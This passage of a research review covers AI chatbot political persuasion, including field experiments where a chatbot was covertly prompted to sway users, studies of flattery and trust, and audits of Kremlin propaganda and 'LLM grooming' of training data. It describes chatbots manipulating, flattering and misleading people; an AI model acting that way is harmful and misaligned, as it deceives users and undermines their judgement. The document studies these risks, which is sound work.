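Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had reached a similar view in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* because there was no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. That is weak evidence against hidden persuasion, which nobody would report if it worked as intended. The randomised experiment by Velez and colleagues is much better evidence, though it has several limits.

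The plausible range for the hidden effect is zero to 0.069 SD, so we can't be sure there was any effect. The researchers call it statistically significant because they had planned a one-sided test, which checks only for movement towards the chatbot's side. But even 0.069 SD is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so we can be confident that hidden persuasion was much weaker.

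The hidden-persuasion group's result comes from a comparison with the control and open-persuasion groups combined. This choice could also raise suspicion, since a larger comparison group makes a small effect easier to detect, but the comparison is among the preregistered hypotheses. The researchers report changing to a combined group only for the weekly surveys, where they found no effect either way. Combining the groups is also reasonable because both used the same unmodified chatbot until the final survey, and their views just before the last conversation differed by only 0.009 SD.

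The researchers registered the plan on 6 August, a day after the treatment began but before collecting any outcomes. The biggest later change was adding the economics story and conversation starters in September to create more openings for the chatbot to raise basic income. Every group saw these, so they didn't bias the comparison, but they probably made the chatbot raise the subject more often.

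The participants weren't typical voters either. Fewer than one in a thousand invitees enrolled, and 51% of those assigned to a group were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of all registered voters in the three states.

Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in most real cases, because people have firmer views on polarised issues and well-known candidates, and give a chatbot fewer chances to bring them up. On the platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems and another 4.5% everyday money and work. Only 0.3% concerned immigration, 0.04% abortion and about 0.7% the midterm elections, even though the treatment ended five weeks before the vote. As in company logs, political questions were rare, and the people who ask them tend to be the hardest to persuade. The payments also encouraged people to chat more than they might have otherwise.

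There are also reasons to think a determined company could be more persuasive. The researchers changed only the system prompt and told the chatbot to be restrained. A company could also train the model to be more persuasive, which made a considerable difference for some models in Hackenburg's experiments, or have it draw on slanted sources. It would have years to build familiarity instead of four weeks, and its users wouldn't have signed a consent form mentioning persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that warning people about a chatbot's political bias made it 23% to 28% less persuasive, though the consent form was much vaguer than such a warning.

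A company would also usually want to move everyone in the same direction, but this chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. It moved opponents of basic income by 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022 SD, perhaps because arguments in favour were easier to work into a conversation. A shift of 1 percentage point among users could matter in a close election, although the plausible range for that figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

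The biggest limit is that the instruction confined the chatbot to a sentence or two. A company could slant its chatbot's full answers to questions that people already ask, such as which candidates are running for county judge and what they have done, without waiting for an opening. The social media test and Fisher's budget task are closer to this situation, and both found clear effects. But audits would be more likely to catch such a slant.

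## Whether trust makes people easier to persuade

Suspicion of a chatbot makes people somewhat harder to persuade, but their stated trust in chatbots poorly predicts how much one will influence them. In some experiments, a warning reduced persuasion with almost no change in trust, while in another, people who were warned trusted the chatbot less but were influenced almost as much.

The simplest evidence is a correlation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI changed their minds less after talking to a chatbot. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion moved people who had trusted the platform beforehand by 0.060 SD and those who hadn't by 0.021 SD. This comparison was planned in advance, but the difference wasn't statistically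 significant (p = 0.38). Working backwards from that p-value gives a plausible range for the difference of about −0.05 to 0.13 SD, so trust could have tripled the effect or made no difference.

Even a solid correlation between trusting chatbots and being persuaded by them wouldn't show that trust was the cause. People who trust chatbots may also know less about the subject, or be more easily persuaded by anyone. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change how trustworthy a chatbot seems to a randomly chosen group, then compare how often people in that group and the others are persuaded.

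### A warning that the chatbot favours the other party

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant first saw one of four screens, chosen at random, and then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

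| Screen before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No information | 1.20 | – |
| General note about bias | 1.17 | about 2% |
| Light warning of bias against own party | 0.93 | 23% (plausible range 9–35%) |
| Heavy warning of bias against own party | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

In the light warning, Republicans read that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of left-leaning material, which could cause "subtle biases against conservative positions". Democrats read that material from cable news, X and conservative websites could cause the opposite bias. The heavy warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each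 group also saw a photo of him with a politician from the other party.

The percentages may understate how much the warnings reduced persuasion. Every participant began by agreeing with a mistaken belief, so average agreement would probably have fallen a little without any persuasion, and the study had no group that skipped the conversation. If this accounted for 0.2 points of the fall in each group, the heavy warning would have reduced the chatbot's own effect by 34%, from 1.00 to 0.66 points.

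Most of the persuasive effect remained either way. In the transcripts, people who saw the heavy warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they didn't tune out. Their general trust in chatbots fell by only 0.10 SD, and the warnings had similar effects whether people had trusted AI a lot or a little at the start. The warning probably worked more by putting people on guard in that conversation than by changing their opinion of chatbots in general.

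### A warning that somebody may be using the chatbot

The general note had almost no effect in that study, yet Orchinik and Rand roughly halved persuasion with a short paragraph that didn't mention a party either. The wording may explain the difference. Orchinik and Rand told people that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". DiGiuseppe and Robison's general note said that developers design these systems to be balanced and work to reduce bias, which some readers may have found reassuring. People seem to react more to the idea that somebody is using a chatbot to influence them than to the idea that it is imperfect. The two studies used different subjects and models, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

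Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the change in their views by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and the reduction was 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. When the results are pooled as percentages, the warning reduced the change in views by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take, in addition to warning them, made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance.

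A longer lesson had a similar result. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that playing the part of a language model in training for about 15 minutes made people harder to persuade but didn't change their trust in AI. In the same study, people's stated trust didn't predict how far a chatbot persuaded them.

Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning shortly before the conversation. If the same warning appeared every time people opened ChatGPT, they might soon stop reading it.

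### Labels that only say "AI"

Telling people that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Messages with the AI label were 1.0 point less persuasive than those with the human label, a difference well within the margin of error, and no less persuasive than those with no label. Older people, however, responded less favorably to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

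Other research is more consistent than it looks, because some studies ask people to rate an argument instead of measuring whether it changed their views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, cites an experiment in which people rated identical arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. People can rate an argument lower because of its author and still come to agree with it.

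Labels have a larger effect on images than on written arguments. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling an AI-generated image reduced belief in what the image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. A photo of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone took it there, but the strength of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

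### Trust that comes from use

People also come to trust a chatbot by using it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it each day, rated it as more competent and became more inclined to follow its advice. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations, or a profile from a questionnaire, hardly changed these trends. On the first day, people were less inclined to follow advice from the personalised versions.

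After the fifth conversation, the researchers tested over-reliance by having the chatbot suggest uses for a household item, some of them impossible. People with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible uses than the other participants did. But everyone in the study had used a chatbot for five days, so the test can't show whether familiarity made people less careful. None of the conversations were about politics.

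Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, changed trust more directly by giving a chatbot a good or bad record. In one experiment, students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed four of them with a chatbot that was either right about all four or wrong about all four. On a fifth question, the chatbot argued against a correct answer that the students were, on average, 95% sure of.

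| | Chatbot had been right | Chatbot had been wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students saw the correct answer after each round | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students didn't see it | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

A good record clearly made the chatbot more persuasive, but only when students could see the record. The difference in the bottom row could be chance. This trust may not come from the chatbot's conversational skill, because a good record also helped when the chatbot gave an answer without any argument (25% persuaded, compared with 6%).

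The researchers expected people to be wary at first and to trust the chatbot more as it proved reliable. But in an earlier experiment without feedback, the chatbot persuaded about nine in ten students on questions they were unsure of, regardless of its track record. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65%).

People rarely get feedback on the answers a chatbot gives to political questions, so someone who asks about rent control every month for years may never find out which answers were wrong. Even students who did see the errors had trouble interpreting them. They thought it about as likely that the chatbot had made mistakes as that somebody had instructed it to mislead them, which was the real explanation.

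### Flattery

Flattery can influence people even when they recognize it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot came away about 2 points more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and less willing to make up. They also trusted the chatbot about half a point more. When the chatbot's manner was more human-like, flattery added almost nothing to trust but still made people about 2 points more convinced they had been right, so extra trust can't be the main reason flattery works.

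A test of warnings supports the same conclusion. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might validate people even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 SD, depending on the kind of trust, but left people about as sure that they were right and no more willing to apologise. The results don't rule out a small benefit, but the warning had much less effect than Orchinik and Rand's. Perhaps people are less inclined to resist a chatbot that agrees with them than one that argues with them.

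Obvious flattery may put people off. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people trusted a chatbot less when it seemed fawning (a correlation of about −0.3) and more when it seemed enthusiastic (about 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no link with trust, so a chatbot that quietly agrees with someone's politics would give them little reason to be suspicious. However, flattery was the strategy most associated with success in Jones and colleagues' conversations, though it may be easier for a chatbot to compliment someone who is already starting to agree.

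### What protection costs

DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was correcting mistakes, so their warnings made people less likely to accept accurate information. Among participants who had strongly held a mistaken belief, 34% abandoned it when they saw no warning, compared with 22% after the heavy warning. Labels can have a similar effect. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted labelled headlines even if they were true or a person had written them.

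Accusations of bias are also easy to make. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans and Democrats opposite things about the same chatbot, using only true facts about Altman, and both groups became harder to persuade. A politician who dislikes chatbots' answers about a tax cut could choose facts to suit each audience in the same way. Trump has often called AI "woke", and Musk, who owns a competing chatbot, blames "woke" training data for left-wing bias in AI. Both have an interest in saying so, but several studies have found a left-leaning slant. A false accusation could work as well as a true one, though, and a government whose claims chatbots keep correcting would have a good reason to make one.

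### Measuring calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a chatbot is on a given subject. Someone with calibrated trust might accept a chatbot's answer about the date of an election, check its description of a candidate's voting record, and ignore its assessment of the company that built it.

A questionnaire can't measure this, because "I trust it" may be a sensible answer about one chatbot and a foolish one about another. Researchers have to know which answers are right and record which ones people accept. A simple score is

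discrimination = share of correct answers accepted − share of incorrect answers accepted

Suppose a chatbot gives 80 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones, and a user accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones. The score, the difference between these two rates, is 30 percentage points. After a warning, the user accepts 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones, so the score falls to 20. Researchers who measured only belief in false answers would count the warning as a success because the user now believes 8 of them instead of 12, but the user also rejects 24 correct answers they would have accepted before.

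Jones and colleagues' results show how much the score depends on what people already know. On the first question students discussed, which they tended to feel sure about, the chatbot won over 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, a gap of 27 points. On the questions they were least sure of, the gap disappeared. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so their judgement is probably at its worst in ordinary use.

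Trusting a chatbot too little is also a mistake. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students working on quiz problems ignored correct suggestions from ChatGPT and got the answer wrong in 14.6% of attempts, and followed incorrect suggestions in about 4%. The difference doesn't prove that they trusted ChatGPT too little, because it may have given few incorrect suggestions. A fair comparison would divide each figure by how often ChatGPT gave that kind of suggestion.

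Some designs may help people tell good answers from bad ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources helped them accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. This benefit probably depends on people opening the sources, which many of CNTI's interviewees didn't do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends plain summaries of how well a chatbot performs, since a benchmark score of 85% means little to most users.

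Orchinik and Rand haven't yet tested their warning on accurate or beneficial persuasion. Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, but researchers could test a warning on answers that a politically mixed panel had rated as balanced or slanted. A good warning would make people more sceptical of the slanted answers without making them reject the balanced ones.

Researchers would also need to score politics separately from other subjects. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the students whom the chatbot fooled most often had good reason to trust it, because it had been right four times out of four. A company could exploit that kind of trust with a chatbot that was accurate about recipes, homework and tax forms but slanted only about a law the company wanted to stop.

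## Audits of foreign propaganda in chatbot answers

Audits of foreign propaganda in chatbot answers have rated between 5% and 57% of answers as bad, depending on the study. Much of the spread comes from which questions researchers asked and what they counted as bad. The largest of these audits found that leading models rarely repeat Kremlin narratives. Americans who ask about their own elections seem more likely to get an ordinary mistake than a Kremlin narrative.

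### Choosing claims, questions and models

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, audits chatbots with claims it has already shown to be false. This makes answers easier to score but leaves out propaganda made of opinions or carefully chosen facts. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In one, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one about whether it was true and a leading one that assumed it was, such as why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

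An audit's results depend on the wording and subject of its questions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, asked chatbots 300 questions in five languages and found content from Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of answers. Questions biased in Russia's favour produced more of this content. Questions about peace talks produced twice as many citations of these sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees, so an auditor could raise the overall rate by asking more about peace talks.

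Researchers also have to decide which version of a chatbot to test. Euronews (2026) reported on a study in which chatbots mistook the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, for a genuine human rights group. According to Euronews, OpenAI objected that the study had used a retired model available only to developers. The objection is reasonable, because a developer version may lack the web search, system prompt and filters that ordinary users get, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT would have done better.

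### One question, several failure rates

All six chatbots in NPR's test, and Google's search summary, rejected the premise of the monastery question. As an example with invented numbers, suppose we ask a less consistent chatbot the same question 100 times.

| Answer to "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" | Answers | Link to a Russian state outlet? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blames Russia, correctly | 60 | No |
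| Blames Russia, correctly, and links to the false story as an example | 20 | Yes |
| Reports that each side blames the other | 8 | Yes |
| Declines to answer | 7 | No |
| Gives Ukraine's supposed reasons | 5 | Yes |

The failure rate is 5% if we count only answers that repeat the falsehood, and 20% if we count every answer that doesn't correct it, including refusals. It is 33% if we count answers that link to Russian state media, although 20 of those 33 answers are right.

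Audits differ in whether they count non-answers as failures. In NewsGuard's best-known audit, from March 2025, chatbots repeated a false claim in 34% of answers, gave no answer in 18% and debunked the claim in 48%, according to the breakdown in Riddle, an online journal about Russia. If NewsGuard had counted non-answers as failures too, as it did when it reported a 60% rate for Chinese models, the rate would have been 52%.

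*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reports the highest figure: 57% of chatbot answers to questions about international conflicts cited "state-aligned" media. The category is very broad, since FDD is concerned about state media from Qatar and Turkey as well as Russia and China. FDD also blames paywalls, since many American newspapers block AI companies' web crawlers while state media are free to read. That is a real problem with sources, but a chatbot can cite a state outlet for an accurate report or to show where a false one began.

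Lists of suspect websites can also miss propaganda. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the marked results, because such content also appears on mainstream sites. Smaller language models wrongly flagged pages that discussed a narrative without endorsing it, so an audit that uses a weak model as its judge could report too much propaganda.

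NPR used a stricter rule than most. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. NPR called an answer that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and treated it as a kind of failure. For instance, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, a claim that pro-Russian sites had spread with a fake video. It attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Someone who read the whole answer might doubt the claim, but someone who stopped after two paragraphs would believe it.

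### The Pravda network

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a system of more than 190 websites that it called Portal Kombat (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). The system is now better known as the Pravda network, after the Russian word for "truth". DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes hundreds of sites that collect pro-Kremlin material and republish it, mostly in machine translation, for audiences in more than 80 countries and regions.

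The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, yet hardly anyone seems to read them. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to a report by The Decoder. A later Decoder article, *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, repeats the common explanation that the articles are meant for AI systems. The American Sunlight Project (2025), a nonprofit that studies disinformation, had written on 26 February 2025 that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models, a tactic that became known as "LLM grooming".

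Eight days later, NewsGuard seemed to confirm that it worked. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

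The audit doesn't establish that much. Its 15 stories had all appeared on the network, but the network mostly copies other outlets, so a chatbot could have picked up the same story elsewhere. Only 56 of the 450 answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda site. Sadeghi and Blachez also wrote that all 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated" in Western chatbots' outputs, but 3.6 million is the number the network published, and nobody has shown that chatbots used more than a small part of them. In a similar NewsGuard audit in 2024, chatbots also repeated false stories from Dougan's own network of 167 fake local news sites about a third of the time. Both networks may have successfully groomed the models, but it seems more likely that chatbots would have repeated any obscure false story about as often.

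Dougan's boast is also weak evidence, since propagandists have an interest in exaggerating their success to the people who pay them. A huge number of unread articles might impress a Russian official even if they never affected a chatbot. The articles could also be a serious attempt to influence AI. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls this almost certain and found the network's pages in a web archive that developers use for training. But neither the motive nor the presence of the pages shows how often chatbots repeat the network's claims.

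### When there is little else to cite

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* offers a simpler explanation based on data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover. If a user asks about a supposed secret laboratory in Armenia, a chatbot's search may find only the site that made up the story.

On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. They used the ordinary web versions, and ran four copies of each chatbot in each city because the same question can get different answers. Gemini's verdicts on the false claims differed between copies 17% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

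The 34 citations are the main evidence for data voids. Three of the questions covered well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked, and none of those produced a Pravda link. Five came from NewsGuard's audit and produced 14, while five closely matched obscure Pravda stories and produced 20. Each question was put 32 times, so the rates are

14 ÷ 160 ≈ 9% for NewsGuard's questions, and 20 ÷ 160 ≈ 13% for the obscure ones

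NewsGuard's audit found links to the network in 12% of answers. This is close to the rate in the other study, although the media treated the two studies as contradictory. Their results differ on how often chatbots repeated the network's claims as true.

NewsGuard's questions and scoring may explain part of that disagreement. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* accuses NewsGuard of using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters and of counting some answers against the chatbots even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard hadn't published all its questions or its scoring scheme, so outsiders couldn't check how much this mattered. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the other study left out.

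However, the case against grooming is weaker than the numbers make it look. The researchers reasoned that if grooming worked, Pravda links would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. But a sensible propagandist would target subjects that no one else covers. Making up a story about a secret laboratory creates such a void, because reputable newspapers normally won't have written about it. The paper acknowledges that some voids may be artificial, so grooming and a data void could both explain the same answer.

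The remedy would differ, though. Blocking the Pravda sites would help against this network, but not against another network or the same story on a mainstream site. Fact-checks would fill the void no matter who created it. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who has audited chatbots, told NPR that chatbots present inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers if they are in its training data.

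### 6,000 questions about Ukraine

Thirteen questions are very few. Each one accounts for nearly 8% of the answers, so a single question that fooled most of the chatbots could have produced the whole 5%. NewsGuard's 15 stories have the same problem. If we treat its 450 answers as independent, the margin of error on 33% is about 4 points. But answers about the same story tend to resemble each other. If they always came out the same way, NewsGuard would in effect have only 15 observations, with a margin of

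1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.24

or 24 points. The real margin lies somewhere between the two, and even that assumes that NewsGuard drew its stories at random, which it didn't.

Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University published a study of propaganda in chatbot answers in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in December 2026. An earlier version from May, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), describes software that samples Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, turns both into questions and scores the answers. The researchers put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model.

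In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to check whether each answer repeated a Kremlin narrative, presented the Kremlin's perspective without correction, or cited a Kremlin-linked site. They report that under 10% of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives when the question came from propaganda, and even fewer did for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models gave the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time. They sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often.

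No model did best on every measure, so the ranking depends on which measure is used. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely sided with the Kremlin's positions.

Greene and Shapiro say that earlier work exaggerated the problem mainly because it lacked scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because a small sample can err in either direction, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a low rate with a tiny one. The choice of questions is a more likely explanation. Someone testing whether a chatbot can be fooled will naturally look for difficult questions, and the resulting rate is a poor guide to how the chatbot handles the questions people normally ask. Greene and Shapiro used software to generate their questions from a sample, so nobody picked them one by one.

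A rate under 10% isn't negligible either. If the rate were 9% and answers were independent, someone who asked ten questions based on Kremlin propaganda would have a 61% chance of getting at least one answer that supported it (1 − 0.91^10). Probably few people ask ten such questions, but those who do may already read pro-Kremlin sites.

The study also covers only one war, which journalists have reported on intensively for years. A chatbot may do worse on a border dispute that few reporters cover. An answer can also favour one side without making any false claims. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined how models write about the same war, including the emotional language and place names they use, and found stable leanings in models that standard tests of factual accuracy would rate as neutral.

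### Chatbots, search results and search summaries

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested whether people would do better with an ordinary search than with a chatbot. They put their 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and NPR checked the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks. The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The search engines left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did.

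The comparison favored the search engines because a page of results passed if at least one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, even if most people would have clicked on another. The chatbots still did better. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so their advantage probably came from how they used the sources. For example, when ChatGPT was asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, its answer included a note that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

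AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, though, so its result is based on at most 14 answers. Google showed one for 27 of the questions and doesn't let people turn summaries off.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first point is fair, since these questions don't measure how often a typical user runs into propaganda. But testing them shows how chatbots answer someone who has just seen the monastery story on social media and wants to check it, which is when a good answer matters most.

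Microsoft no longer shows summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent it, and Google said that some of its answers had already changed. Repeating the test with the same questions would therefore show an improvement even if the products were no better at handling new falsehoods.

### Estonia's ranking of 60 models

The government-funded Institute of the Estonian Language tested the models without web search. According to The Decoder, the institute's 2026 benchmark has 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, with neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Answers score from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5.

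Anthropic's Claude models took the top places. Trabucchi, in *European AI and the propaganda test*, puts the French company Mistral 47th out of 60, behind Chinese models. Desmarais (2026), in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda*, reports that the institute considered all four Mistral models it tested likely to use Russian propaganda in their answers.

The judge was also a Claude model, which could have biased the result because a language model may prefer answers that resemble its own. Experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, validated the judge, which should limit this bias without ruling it out. Greene and Shapiro found that Claude almost always corrects the Kremlin's perspective, which also makes the result more believable. The institute publishes the leaderboard's data, according to its page *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, so readers can check it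 for errors.

The ranking doesn't measure the Pravda network's influence on search, since the models couldn't search. A low rank also doesn't show how often a model repeats propaganda. For that, The Decoder cites a NewsGuard study that gave Mistral a misinformation rate of 36.67%. Eleven bad answers out of 30 would give that figure, so it may be less precise than its two decimals suggest.

### Better models or different methods?

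| Audit | When | Questions or claims | What the rate counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Published March 2025 | 15 false stories, 450 answers | Repeats the false claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | April 2025 | 13 questions, 416 answers | Supports the false claim | 5% |
| FDD | Published March 2026 | About 180 questions | Cites state-aligned media | 57% |
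| NPR | July 2026 | 30 questions, six chatbots | Doesn't clearly debunk the claim | About 25% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Published December 2026 | 6,000 questions, nearly 90,000 answers | Aligns with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Progress in AI can't explain much of the gap between the two studies from spring 2025, because they took place within weeks of each other and both included GPT-4o. FDD's 57% counts citations, so it doesn't mean that chatbots got worse in the following year.

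The best sign of improvement is the share of answers that debunked a false story, which rose from 48% in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit to about 75% in its 2026 test with NPR. NewsGuard chose the claims and wrote the fact-checks both times. Newer models and web search, which all six chatbots in the later test had, probably explain part of the rise. But the later test dropped several of the earlier chatbots, including Mistral's, and used different stories and possibly a different scoring rule. It also asked two questions per story, while the earlier audit apparently asked three (it collected 450 answers from ten chatbots on 15 stories). We can't say how much of the 27-point rise is due to these changes in the test.

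Newer models aren't always better. Mistral's Medium 3.5, the company's newest model in the Estonian benchmark, finished in the bottom third. To tell whether scores changed because models improved or because audits used different methods, researchers would have to ask old and new models the same unpublished questions and score the answers by the same rule. Companies retire old models, so someone would need to save the models' answers in advance.

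### Ordinary mistakes about voting

A chatbot can also mislead voters without any propagandist. Before the 2026 midterms, the Washington Post had chatbots write 3,000 voter guides. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that they failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and that 22% of the districts they did give were wrong. The share of correct districts was therefore

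0.52 × 0.78 ≈ 0.41

or 41%. About 11% were wrong and the rest were missing. Wilkins's article calls this a "nearly 48-percent error rate", but someone who gets no district knows to look elsewhere, while someone who gets the wrong one may spend an evening reading about candidates who aren't on their ballot. ChatGPT also gave a Missouri voter a Senate race that wasn't happening.

These mistakes are more common than Kremlin narratives were in Greene and Shapiro's audit, though finding a district is harder than answering a question about the war. They aren't designed to push voters towards one party. Auditors can't tell random errors from planted ones by looking at a single wrong answer, but over many answers random errors should hurt both sides, while planted ones should mostly help the same side. The false information in the guides usually came from AI-generated websites, which had filled a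 gap in local coverage much as the Pravda sites do, but apparently without a political aim.

Incomplete answers can also keep people from voting. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common questions about registration, polling places and voting by mail. Accuracy was improving, but answers were often incomplete or inconsistent, and the two products referred voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

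Greene and Shapiro, working with the University of Pennsylvania, asked models about eligibility and about when, where and how to vote in the 2026 election, and every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. Fortune (2024) reported that AI models also gave false election information more often in Spanish before the 2024 presidential election. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported that 48% of answers in that test, across both languages, contained incorrect information. A likely cause of the gap is that there is much less text about American local elections in Spanish than in English. The gap can make voting harder for Spanish-speaking citizens even if nobody intended it, and an audit conducted only in English would miss it.

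## State media in training data and search results

A government that controls its country's press can affect a foreign company's chatbot, because chatbots learn from the open web and the government decides much of what the web contains in that country's language. This does not require planting false stories or having any power over the company. The government can publish a lot of text with the same message, delete criticism, and leave its outlets free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers.

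Suppose that 100 web pages discuss a president, 50 favourably and 50 critically. Censors delete 40 of the critical pages, so 83% of the remaining pages are favourable. State outlets then publish another 100 favourable pages, which raises the share to 94%. If half of the ten surviving critical pages are behind a paywall, a crawler can collect only 5 critical pages and 150 favourable ones, so 97% are favourable. A model trained on these pages will tend to describe the president favourably, and its developer may never notice the cause.

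The main evidence that state media control affects chatbots' output comes from six linked studies by Waight and colleagues, published in Nature in 2026. Five are about China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries. The researchers believe the influence has been unintentional because governments were writing for people, not chatbots. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they say they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but they expect governments to try.

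### Scripted news in the training data

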